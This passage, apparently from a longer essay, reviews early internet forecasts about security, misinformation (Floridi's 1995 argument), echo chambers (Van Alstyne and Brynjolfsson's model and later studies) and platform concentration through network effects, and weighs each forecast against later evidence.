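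Delay made the network harder to change. In 1975 Postel's proposal required new software in the IMPs and in any host that wanted to use the instruction. By early 1989 a change to the whole internet meant persuading the owners of more than 60,000 computers. Anyone who departs from a shared standard also risks losing contact with those who keep to it, and early adopters of a security measure may gain little until others follow. Namibia, for example, was one of the first countries to adopt DNSSEC, which lets computers check that the internet address they receive for a website is genuine. Ben Fuller, who helped to run Namibia's internet domain, told Pew Research Center in 2014 that DNSSEC was neither complicated nor prohibitively expensive, yet local interest had been disappointing.

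Some of the people responsible for the internet thought that tighter control would have held it back. An official at the defense research agency that created ARPANET told GAO that decentralization had given the internet the flexibility to keep growing. The agency had left security to individual sites because it believed they could best judge what their systems needed, and it saw its own job as research rather than running a proven service. The number of listed hosts rose from about 200 in 1982 to 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 two years later, far faster than anyone had expected. This growth fits the official's view, but it doesn't show how a stricter network would have fared. Minitel spread quickly with government backing, though only within France and with free equipment.

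The argument is persuasive against requiring encryption and proof of identity from every user in 1975, when few civilians could have afforded either. But it is a poor defense of the failures GAO found in 1989, because sites could have chosen better passwords and installed the fixes they already had without keeping anyone off the network.

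## Misinformation, which a philosopher described in 1995

The engineers who built ARPANET worried about unwanted messages and intruders, but in the 1990s many enthusiasts expected the network to correct false statements by itself. They reasoned that anyone who could publish a falsehood online could also publish a correction, so more speakers should mean fewer lasting errors.

### The belief that open networks favor truth

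Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, made the argument in legal terms. In *Libel, Public Figures, and the Net*, Godwin (1994) asked why so few people had sued over insults on the internet. American courts make it harder for public figures to win libel cases, partly because famous people, unlike most private people, can get a reply into the press. On Usenet everybody could reply, and the victim of 100 lines of lies could post 500 lines of refutation, probably in the same discussion group. Godwin predicted that libel suits would "never be a significant factor" in online arguments. In a speech that November, collected by Elon University, he said the internet promised to be "the most democratizing communications medium in the history of the planet".

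Michael Hauben accepted that openness also attracted cranks and conspiracy theorists. In an essay for The Amateur Computerist's *Internet* (1997), he argued that other users would scrutinize them, and that an "uncensored environment leads to a sorting out of mis-truths from thoughtful convictions". He had a good example in Intel's Pentium chip. Usenet users had discovered a fault in it, and the pressure that followed forced Intel to recall it.

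In 1998, Tom Regan described in *How the Internet Is Turning the Public Into a Media Watchdog*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, how CNN came to retract a story that US forces had used nerve gas on deserters. A retired general used e-mail and military websites to find people who had taken part in the operation, then used what they told him to discredit the story. Regan expected that bad reporting would now be "spotted and condemned in a wink".

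In both cases, people with first-hand knowledge were correcting a company. Intel and CNN had reputations to protect and customers to lose, unlike the anonymous author of a rumor.

Some people who held this belief knew a good deal about rumors. *Struggle in Cyberspace* (Katz, 1998) describes an e-mail about a gang that stole kidneys from business travelers, which frightened scores of workers around Philadelphia. Katz also recalled that Pierre Salinger, a former presidential press secretary, had publicized documents from the internet that turned out to be fakes. He nevertheless concluded that cyberspace "bodes well for the future, both of people and of facts". His main support was a 1956 study of a printers' union, which found that having many stakes in many venues helps preserve democracy but did not show that it helps people get their facts right.

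The belief made more sense on the internet of the time than it does now. In a mailing list post titled *Coursey on IP WITH NASTY EDITORS COMMENTS*, Belove (2005) pointed out that corrections on such a list are as prominent as the original story and reach the same readers. A newspaper prints them in small type on an inside page. When most online discussion took place on mailing lists and in Usenet groups, a correction had a fair chance of reaching the people who needed it.

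### Floridi's argument

Luciano Floridi, a research fellow in philosophy at Oxford, asked how long this would last and gave his answer at a conference in Rome in November 1995. The published version, *Brave.Net.World* (Floridi, 1996), begins by defining disinformation broadly, as arising "whenever the process of information is defective". The process can lack objectivity, as in propaganda; completeness, as when a state erases a disgraced person from its records; or pluralism, as under censorship.

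None of these defects has to be deliberate, so Floridi's usage is wider than the modern one. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) follows most researchers in calling a falsehood disinformation if the people spreading it know it is false, and misinformation if they don't.

Floridi's example of the unintentional kind was an e-mail warning about "Good Times", a computer virus that didn't exist. Worried users kept forwarding it to one another, and nobody could stop it. He thought accidental errors in older media mostly arose when someone produced the text, as when a medieval copyist missed a line. On the internet, he thought the greater danger was that errors would spread, because copying was so quick and easy. The hoax was also a problem for Godwin and Hauben's view, since they relied on ordinary users to correct errors, and ordinary users were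 spreading this one.

For deliberate disinformation, Floridi set out three conditions that make a medium effective:

1. **Ignorance.** The sender has information that the receiver lacks. It helps if the source has authority and the audience is naive.
2. **Coercion.** The sender can suppress denials and corrections, preferably without anyone noticing.
3. **Impotence.** The receiver has no easy way to check whether the information is objective, complete and balanced by other sources.

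Newspapers, radio and television had often met all three, but the internet of 1995 met them poorly. Its users were a few million educated people who would have struggled to fool one another. Any of them could publish, so there was no fixed division between senders and receivers. The internet also gave would-be censors another medium to control, and its openness made checking easier. Floridi therefore saw "no reasons to be worried" yet.

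So far he agreed with the optimists. But he separated the advantages built into the technology, such as its low cost and two-way design, from one that was merely "contingent", its small and educated user base. He expected three changes in the first decade of the 2000s.

The first was a mass audience. With thousands of mailing lists, nobody could follow more than a fraction of what went on. Users would split into interest groups, and the gap between those who knew something and those who didn't would return. A larger population would contain more people with the wish and skill to deceive others internationally, and it would make deception worth the effort, just as it would attract advertisers.

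Another concern was the merging of newspapers, broadcasting and the internet into a single digital system. Readers can check a newspaper against a television channel when the two have different owners. They would lose that check if monopolies controlled the merged system.

Floridi called the third change "self-disinformation". He predicted that people would soon be able to tailor their sources to their tastes. He thought a person in such a "comfortable data niche" would be at greater risk than someone who read only their own party's newspaper, and would also believe they were better informed.

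He proposed three remedies. The first was a set of services to certify the integrity and quality of online information. The idea built on Floridi (1995), in *Internet*, which called for institutions around the world to create something like a virtual national library. He noted that CNN's business pages carried a disclaimer of liability even for inaccuracy, which no newspaper of the time would have printed. The second was antitrust action to keep sources plural, though he believed economic interests had already won the first round in the United States in 1995. The third was education, because people who could avoid unwelcome information would need a reason to seek it out.

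### What he foresaw and what he lacked

By 2016 the internet's audience was large enough to make deception worthwhile. Young people in the Macedonian town of Veles earned advertising money that year from websites full of invented stories about the US election. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg with links to the Russian government, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. Floridi had anticipated both in outline. He had compared deceivers to advertisers, and in a footnote he quoted a US government warning that cyberspace was "the new frontier for scam artists". But he pictured technically skilled individuals and did not mention governments hiring people to do this full time.

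His second condition turned out to be less important than he thought. The people who wrote the false stories of 2016 couldn't suppress the corrections, which anyone could find with a search engine, but they didn't need to, because most people who saw a false story never saw the correction.

*Advertise That I May Hear Ye*, Gowder's 1998 seminar paper at Harvard, supplies much of what Floridi's account was missing. Enthusiasts praised the internet for its "cheap speech", but Gowder objected that speech had always been free, since anyone can shout into a well, and that only an audience costs money. He concluded that the internet made audiences cheaper only for corporations and the wealthy. Veles fits his premise that audiences have a price, though not his conclusion about who benefits. When a website earns money from each visitor, an invented story that draws a crowd pays as well as a true one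 and costs much less to produce.

Floridi also wrote before new mechanisms made sharing so easy. People who forwarded "Good Times" had to choose whom to send it to. Twitter's retweet button, introduced in 2009, sent a post to all of a user's followers with a click or two. Ranked feeds can then show the post to more people. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which a platform that maximizes engagement ends up amplifying misinformation.

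As for self-disinformation, people do sort themselves into like-minded groups, but less completely than he feared.

The optimists were right that people would keep posting refutations. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users made 96 percent of the corrections, and these drew more attention than those from professional fact-checkers. But it adds that users sometimes dispute true posts. Corrections may also do little to the standing of the person corrected. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that people don't lose followers when their posts attract community fact-checks. Godwin himself later came to support "reasonable steps to limit intentionally harmful speech" in *Did The Early Internet Activists Blow It?* (2020).

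### Who read the paper

On the first of the five tests, Floridi named the harm better than the videotex team did when it warned of "manipulation" in 1982. He distinguished deliberate deception from careless forwarding and from a poor choice of sources. But his definition was so broad that almost any fault in the news would count. He also didn't say what people would be wrong about, or what they would do as a result.

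Floridi identified part of the cause, as the events of 2016 show, and his timing was reasonable. Facebook and Twitter both started in the decade he named, although the alarm about misinformation came later. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) counted 118 academic papers that mentioned misinformation in 2011 and 3,380 in 2023, with the surge beginning in 2016. These counts measure scholars' attention, not harm, but they show how long before most scholars Floridi described the problem.

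The warning failed the fourth test. Floridi spoke to Italian philosophers and published in *The Electronic Library*, a journal for librarians. Some people outside those fields could have come across the argument, because Howard Rheingold, a well-known writer on online communities, posted Floridi's text on his website. By early 2024, the citation index Exaly had counted 61 citations, a modest number for a paper on what had become a very large subject. Librarians could help certify quality, but they couldn't break up a monopoly or redesign a social network. Years later, The Verge's *Elon Musk Thinks You Can Crowdsource Truth* still claimed that "nobody thought about the horrible things people might do" on an open internet.

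Most action against misinformation came after 2016, and there is little reason to credit Floridi with it, though it overlaps with his list. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) collected eleven proposals from interviews, and a majority of the misinformation experts who rated them supported eight. The proposals fall into four groups: educating people, labeling misinformation, providing evidence and deleting misinformation. Floridi had asked for education, and labels partly serve the purpose of his certificates. Antitrust is not one of the four groups. Deletion was not on his list, and it is hard to reconcile with his theory, in which removing sources can itself be a form of disinformation.

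The nearest thing to his certificates is a technical standard called Content Credentials, which records who made a photograph or video and how they edited it. It certifies where a file came from, which is easier than certifying that its content is true. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that few members of the public understand or use such tools.

### How much false content people see

Floridi did not estimate the size of the harm, and researchers still disagree about it. But according to *Misinformation Research Continues to be Urgent Science* (2025), roughly 70 percent of Americans regard misinformation as a major threat, more than worry about climate change or infectious disease.

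Measured exposure is low by comparison. In 2020 Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media consumption. They identified fake news using lists of websites known for it. For someone who spends eight hours a day with media, 0.15 percent would be about 43 seconds.

Exposure to misinformation is also very uneven. In a study published in 2019, Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts with US voter records and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to fake news sites during the 2016 election campaign. On those figures, the average member of that group saw about 400 times as much as the average member of the other 99 percent.

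In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that misinformation is too rare to matter, arguing that its prevalence is "nonnegligible" under a reasonably inclusive definition. The definition makes a large difference because estimates based on a list of fake news sites leave out misleading stories in ordinary newspapers.

In a 2024 study of vaccine stories on Facebook, Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines but had not been flagged by fact-checkers reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. One popular headline accurately reported that a doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, although there was no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. Floridi's definition covers this case because it includes incomplete information.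 That breadth makes his forecast hard to prove wrong, but it also makes the definition a better guide to the harm than a list of bad websites.

### What exposure does to beliefs and behavior

Experiments mostly test brief exposure. Researchers question people, show them false claims, and question them again. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) reports that in some of these studies even minimal exposure made claims more familiar and more believable, immediately and a week later, while in others it did not change behavior. Researchers have few tools for measuring what people see over months or years, partly because their access to data is limited. They can also compare regions where more or less misinformation circulates, but it is hard to know who in a region saw any.

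An experiment lasting a few minutes can neither demonstrate nor rule out a slow effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for American psychologists, still lists how much misinformation affects real-world behavior among the significant open questions.

The main disagreement is about what people would have done without the falsehood. Ecker and colleagues hold that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviors. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that it mostly appeals to people who are already mistrustful or polarized. On this view, a parent who distrusts doctors may repeat the false claim that vaccines cause autism, but would have refused the vaccine anyway. If they are right, removing the false claim would achieve little unless someone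 also dealt with the distrust.

Exaggerating the problem of misinformation can also do harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research in which alarming talk about misinformation lowered people's confidence in democracy and increased their support for restrictions on speech. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues compare the current concern with the "Satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when many Americans believed that secret cults were abusing children. The comparison is a useful caution, but it doesn't show how much harm misinformation does.

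Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues belong to a third group, neither alarmed nor dismissive, who expect particular falsehoods to do harm in particular circumstances. They examined 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, all about material that AI had made or might have made. They judged that 46 of the items had substantive potential for harm and 66 had little or none. In 24 of those 66 cases, too few people believed the claim, in 19 the subject was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate. Fact-checkers choose claims that look important, so the harmless share of all falsehoods is probably higher. The study rated potential harm, which is a matter of judgment, rather than demonstrated harm.

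This third view explains how a small average effect can accompany serious damage. The broadcaster Alex Jones claimed for years that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax, and people who believed him harassed the families of the dead children. In 2022 a Connecticut jury ordered him to pay $965 million to some of those families and an FBI agent. A national survey of attitudes would hardly have registered the harassment. Posting 500 lines of refutation, as Godwin had suggested, would not have helped the families, because Jones's audience had already decided not to believe them.

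Crises are the other case where averages mislead. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northern England. Within hours, people online were falsely claiming that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Rioters attacked the town's mosque the next day, and later attacked hotels elsewhere housing asylum seekers. Altay and Mercier could fairly say that the anger behind the riots was much older than the rumor. But they accept that misinformation shapes the specific form that false beliefs take, and in a riot that form can determine whom the crowd attacks.

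## Echo chambers, which were predicted by a formal model and proved weaker than feared

Floridi thought that people who chose their own sources would drift apart, but he had no way to work out when this would happen. A year after his talk in Rome, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT's business school built a mathematical model of a similar worry. Their paper won a best-paper award at a conference in Cleveland in December 1996, and *Science* ran a short version. In the full text, *Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997), they asked whether the internet would produce a "global village" or separate groups with little contact between them. When such a group is political, people now tend to call it an echo chamber, meaning that its members mostly meet views they already hold.

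### A model of who talks to whom

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson described each person in the model by three things:

- Access, A, is the number of people the person can reach. It is small in a village, and the internet raises it towards the whole population.
- Capacity, C, is the number of people the person can deal with at once. The internet does little for it, because faster transmission doesn't help over "the last 12 inches" between the monitor and the brain.
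- The knowledge profile is a list of how much the person knows about each topic, including what their contacts know.

In the model, the similarity between two people is the cosine of the angle between their knowledge profiles. It is 1 if both know the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a baker has two units of knowledge about bread and one each about beer and meat, while a brewer has one, two and one. Multiplying topic by topic and adding gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Each profile has a length of √6, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 5/6, or about 0.83.

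Their other measure, the balkanization index, measures how little the memberships of different communities overlap. A community here means everyone with access to one type of knowledge. For each pair of communities, the number of shared members is squared and divided by the product of the two communities' sizes. The index is 1 minus the average result, so it is 0 when everyone belongs to every community and 1 when communities share no members.

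Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson then worked through an example with twelve people, four of each of three types. At first, people can reach only those who live nearby, so they form small mixed groups. Average similarity is 0.77 and the index is 0.35. Then everybody gains access to everybody else, but capacity stays limited and people prefer their own type. The index rises to 1. Average similarity falls to 3/11, or 0.27, because each person now has the same profile as the three others of their type and nothing in common with the remaining eight.

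*Global Village or Cyber-Balkans*, a later version of the paper by Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, explains the result as a game. When somebody new comes within reach, a person ignores them unless they are of the same type and have room for another contact. If so, the two connect and each drops a neighbor of a different type. Every swap separates the types further, and no move reverses this.

The result depends on all of these assumptions. With unlimited capacity, everybody would contact everybody, similarity would be 1 and the index 0, which is the global village. A modest rise in capacity changes nothing if people spend it on more contacts of their own type. The index also depends heavily on preferences. In another example, where people have worldwide access and two contacts each, the index is 0.49 if they accept anyone, 0.84 if they reserve one contact for their own type, and 1 if they reserve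 both. A taste for variety lowers the index.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson called division "by no means certain". It depended on whether people's tastes were narrower than the mix of people around them. They suspected that tastes often were narrower, because geography "imposes an unavoidable heterogeneity". They did not think separation was always bad, and noted that oceanographers who conferred online wrote more papers. But they feared that people who screened out opposing views would reinforce their own biases and trust other groups less.

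### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte had already described a product that would make this kind of sorting effortless. A software agent would read every newspaper and news wire and compile an edition for one reader, the "Daily Me". He presented it as a convenience, and thought the same reader might want more surprises on a Sunday afternoon. He forecast the product well but made no claim about its effect on society.

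Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote in *Republic.com* (2001) that the communications market was "rapidly moving" towards a situation in which liberals would read mostly liberals and conservatives mostly conservatives. He thought that newspapers, broadcasters, streets and workplaces exposed people to opinions they had not gone looking for, and that the internet would crowd out these encounters. He also drew on experiments in which like-minded people came to hold more extreme views after discussing an issue.

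In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the political activist Eli Pariser blamed software rather than readers. He argued that search engines and social networks were quietly selecting what each person saw, so people could become isolated without choosing to. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had mentioned filtering without people's "foreknowledge and consent" in 1996, but Pariser made it central to his argument.

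Sunstein's belief that chance encounters are "central to democracy itself" is a value judgment that data can't settle. But researchers can measure whether people meet fewer political opponents online than elsewhere, whether this separation is growing, and whether it makes people more extreme or more hostile.

### How separate people are online

Some of the disagreement over echo chambers is about how to define them. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers* cites a review of 28 studies that found no universally accepted definition. Some researchers look for a group of like-minded people, some for a lack of contact with outsiders, and some for beliefs that grow stronger inside the group. The 1996 model covers only the first two.

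Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, tested Sunstein's comparison. They used browsing records from a panel of more than a million Americans, about 12,000 of whom had answered a survey about their politics. For each news site, they calculated the share of conservatives among visitors who called themselves conservative or liberal. A person's exposure was the average of that share over the sites they visited. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It would be 100 percentage points if conservatives read only Fox News and liberals read only *The New York Times*, and 0 if both groups read only CNN.

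For internet news in 2009, the two averages were 60.6 and 53.1 percent, which gives an index of 7.5 points. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the same index for older media and for people's personal contacts:

| Setting | Isolation index (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
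| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighborhoods | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Sunstein was right that online news divided people more than most older media did, but wrong to expect much variety from workplaces and neighborhoods. The figures for personal contacts are less reliable, because they come from people's own reports of how many strong liberals and strong conservatives they knew. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no rise in online segregation between 2004 and 2008. Most readers went to a few large, fairly centrist sites, and those who visited extreme ones tended to read widely. Visitors to the conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh's site, for example, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited *The New York Times*.

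Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to social media in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matching about 950,000 Twitter accounts to US voter records. For each person, they estimated the share of the 1,000 nearest voters who supported the same party and the share of followed accounts that did. For the median Democrat, the shares were 71 percent among neighbors and 66 percent on Twitter. For the median Republican, they were 57 and 51 percent.

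The two measures are not quite equivalent, since people choose whom to follow but may never speak to a neighbor. Still, the finding concerns a central assumption of the 1996 forecast. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model implies that if people's surroundings are less mixed than their tastes, wider access will expose them to more variety. The model was sound on this point, but they had guessed wrongly about one of its inputs, at least for American politics. They could have roughly checked that guess in 1996 using precinct election results.

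The example of twelve people also gives each person a single type, but real people have several. When a Democrat and a Republican join the same baking forum, sorting by interest mixes them politically.

### The experiment with like-minded sources

Even if people are only slightly separated on average, time spent among the like-minded could still do harm by making them more hostile. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this during the 2020 US presidential election. The team included employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

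The study first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7 percent.

The experiment had 23,377 consenting participants. From late September to late December, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Those posts made up 36.2 percent of what that half saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the other half. Content from the other political side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and content from politically neutral sources rose by more. People in the treated half also saw slightly less uncivil language, but they were more likely to react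 to the like-minded posts they did see.

None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. They included ideological extremity, belief in false claims, and affective polarization, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small, on any of the eight.

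This is strong evidence about three months on Facebook, but weaker evidence about years of use. The participants had already formed their opinions, often over a decade on the site, and they still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. For ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content, and an increase might have had a larger effect. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a like-minded feed is what keeps people hostile from week to week. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, reached a compatible result without an experiment. In two surveys linked to records of online activity, use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

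AI search tools, which summarize the news for each user, have since revived Pariser's concern. In late 2024 *The Washington Post* showed a random group of readers AI-written answers above the usual search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied 37,561 readers, reports that those who got the answers consumed 69 percent more information on widely read topics and also read about a wider range of topics. However, most of the increase in information on widely read topics came from the answers themselves, which Lee and colleagues counted as consumed if they appeared on the screen. They also measured topics rather than viewpoints, within one newspaper's archive, so the study can show whether readers have subjects in common but not whether they encounter opposing views.

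### Sorting between platforms

Much of the reassuring evidence predates a change in where Americans talk about politics. Truth Social opened in 2022, the year Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-leaning users later moved to Bluesky. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 elections. On Twitter, left and left-center sources fell from 64 to 44 percent of the links. Bluesky's users leaned strongly left, while Truth Social's users leaned far right. The combined users of Bluesky and Twitter in 2024 had a spread of opinion much like that of Twitter's users in 2020.

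Few people seem to have switched sides. Among 6,786 people active on Twitter in both elections, 96 percent of those on the left and 87 percent of those on the right stayed on the same side. So people with stable views appear to have moved to platforms that suited them, which is close to what Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson described. But people who share political links are a small and unusually committed part of any platform's users, and the study can't show why anyone moved.

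People may sort themselves into echo chambers without preferring to be among those who agree with them. Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, simulated 2,000 users, each holding one of two opinions, spread at random over 20 communities. Each user repeatedly meets ten random members of their community and moves to another random community if too few of the ten agree with them. Even when users leave only if at most one of the ten agrees, the communities become almost uniform in opinion.

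Even such tolerant users separate, because chance leaves some of them heavily outnumbered. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of the ten agrees is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at most one agrees is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 in 100, which is high enough for some users to start leaving. Each time one leaves, those who shared that user's opinion are slightly more outnumbered and so more likely to leave too. Contrary to Pariser, personalization can slow the process, since users who see more agreeable posts have less reason to go. Törnberg also found that users of r/MensRights, a long-running Reddit forum, were more likely to leave if their language was further from the forum's norm. The simulation probably overstates the effect, because real users can belong to many communities at once and often stay for reasons unrelated to politics.

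### Why hostility grew anyway

Americans did come to dislike the other party more. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, people rate each party from 0 to 100. The average gap between their ratings of their own party and of the other party grew from about 27 points in 1978 to about 46 in 2016. The rise began before most Americans had heard of the internet.

Polarization also rose most among the people who used the internet least. In *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that an index of polarization rose twice as much over 20 years among Americans aged 65 and older as among those under 40. Older people could still have absorbed some online hostility secondhand, through television or through politicians who played to an online audience. But Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later found that affective polarization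 had fallen since the 1980s in several other countries where the internet spread, including Germany and Sweden. Causes particular to the United States are therefore more likely to explain most of the rise there. One possible cause is that the two parties now differ more in race, religion and ideology, which gives people more reasons to dislike the other party.

The 1996 model could not have predicted any of this, because its knowledge profiles record what people know, not how they feel about one another. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expected separation to lead to distrust, but their model did not include that step. The expectation may even be wrong. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a model in which showing each group only the other group's posts can make the groups' behavior diverge more than showing each group only its own. This happens when users read posts mainly for their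 content rather than for what they reveal about the author.

Brown and colleagues note that some researchers think contact with political opponents online is itself part of the problem, because people meet far more of them there than at home. The kind of opponent matters too, since someone who mostly sees the angriest members of the other party may come to dislike all of them. *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who compares social media to a funhouse mirror that distorts society's reflection. The Facebook experiment lends little support to the idea that such contact makes people more hostile, since people in the treated group saw about a third more posts from the other side and grew no more hostile. But those posts came from friends, pages and groups that users were already connected to, who may be milder than the strangers people argue with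 on Twitter.

### The groups that averages miss

All of these measures work best for large platforms and ordinary users. Gentzkow and Shapiro listed 1,379 political and news sites but had data on visitors' politics for only 119 of the larger ones. Browsing panels and experiments rely on volunteers, and members of violent groups are unlikely to volunteer. Researchers can see little of what happens in private chats. Di Martino and colleagues had to leave out Voat, Parler and Gab because the sites had closed or become inaccessible. The omission of Gab matters because a 2018 study, cited in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026), found that far-right discussion dominated the site and that it showed strong signs of an echo chamber.

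Gentzkow and Shapiro answer that small sites account for a very small share of what people read. This is a good answer to Sunstein, who was describing the public as a whole, but a weaker one to Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, who also wrote about fringe groups, because a few thousand people in such groups would barely change a national average. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson pointed out that militia members had once been too scattered to form a community, and that the internet let them find one another and "stoke each others’ passions".

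In October 2018 a man who had posted threats against Jews on Gab murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Nobody can say with confidence whether he would have done it without an audience on Gab. Even on Facebook, a fifth of users, nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

### What acting on the warning would have achieved

The warning reached people who could act on it. Sunstein's book was widely read, and he later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Republic.com* he had suggested that partisan websites link to their opponents, and had considered a law requiring popular sites to do so. Congress never passed such a law, so echo chambers don't count as a prevented harm. Sunstein's forecast was a false alarm for most Americans. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had forecast echo chambers only under a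 condition that mostly didn't hold.

If Congress had acted, the law would probably have done little to reduce partisan hostility. Facebook's change to the feed was a stronger measure than a link that readers could ignore, and it did not affect how users felt about the other party.

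## Platform concentration, which economic theory allowed for and policymakers missed

Cass Sunstein worried about a web made up of many partisan sites. The people who wrote the internet's first rules also expected many sites, most of them small, but saw little to worry about. Roger Cochetti, who directed IBM's internet policy from 1994 to 2000, was one of the small group in Washington that wrote those rules. In *I helped write the rules for the internet in the 1990s*, a look back after 25 years published in The Hill, he recalled that most of the Americans involved expected huge growth in niche services, on small websites that people would find with a search engine or by word of mouth. "Few, if any" of his colleagues foresaw businesses that would each serve billions of people.

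Others expected middlemen to disappear, since anyone who made something could now sell it directly. CircleID's *Internet Regulation in the Age of Hyper Giants* (2017) recalls the prediction that the internet's decentralized design would eliminate middlemen, and says it "didn't exactly pan out". Brookings' *Who makes the rules in the new Gilded Age* describes a similar belief that a distributed network would move power away from central institutions, and says companies have instead used that network to "recentralize activity".

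Cochetti thinks his colleagues went wrong because they saw more differences than similarities among the world's 5.7 billion people. That may be part of it, but they could have been right about people's tastes and still wrong about companies, because one company can serve many niches. A single online bookstore, for example, can stock every obscure title. And although opening a website was cheap in 1994, when there were only about 3,000 of them, attracting visitors never was, a point Gowder made in 1998.

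His recollection is good evidence of what this circle believed, but not of what anyone could have known. He also lists detailed profiles of individual consumers among the things "we missed", but the videotex team had described those in 1982. Similarly, policymakers missed concentration although economists already had a theory of how it happens.

### How a small lead grows

A service has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railways: a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge. *Increasing Returns*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, gives a numerical example. If ten telephone customers all call one another once a day, they make about 100 calls. An eleventh customer raises the total to about 121, so 10 percent more customers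 bring about 20 percent more business. This assumes that all the customers want to call one another, which is plausible for ten people but not for ten million.

When two services compete, a network effect can turn luck into a lasting advantage. Suppose two equally good services, A and B, have 50 users each. Of the next 100 people, 60 happen to choose A. (If they were tossing coins, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 18.) A now has 110 users and B has 90. From then on, newcomers favor the larger service by more than its size alone would justify, and divide in proportion to the squares of the two user numbers. The square of 110 is 12,100 and the square of 90 is 8,100, so A gets 60 percent of the newcomers with only 55 percent of the users. Recalculating the split each time the total number of users doubles gives these results:

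| Total users | A's share of users | A's share of the next newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 60% |
| 400 | 57% | 65% |
| 800 | 61% | 71% |
| 1,600 | 66% | 79% |
| 3,200 | 73% | 87% |
| 6,400 | 80% | 94% |
| 12,800 | 87% | 98% |
| 25,600 | 92% | 99% |

A is never better than B. But the result depends on the squares. If newcomers divided in proportion to size, A would stay at about 55 percent, and if they favored the larger service by less than that, B would catch up. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly size attracts people to the particular service.

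### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur analyzed this kind of contest a decade before the web took off. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined a line of people, each replacing an old machine with one of two new technologies, A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

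Suppose A's supporters value A at $5 more than B, B's supporters value B at $5 more than A, and each existing user of a technology adds $2 to its value for everybody. At first, people choose the technology they naturally prefer, so each new user is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Eventually one technology gets three users ahead. If it is A, its three extra users add $6 to its value, which outweighs the $5 by which B's supporters prefer B. The next B supporter therefore chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. With these numbers, it takes only nine people, on average, to settle the contest.

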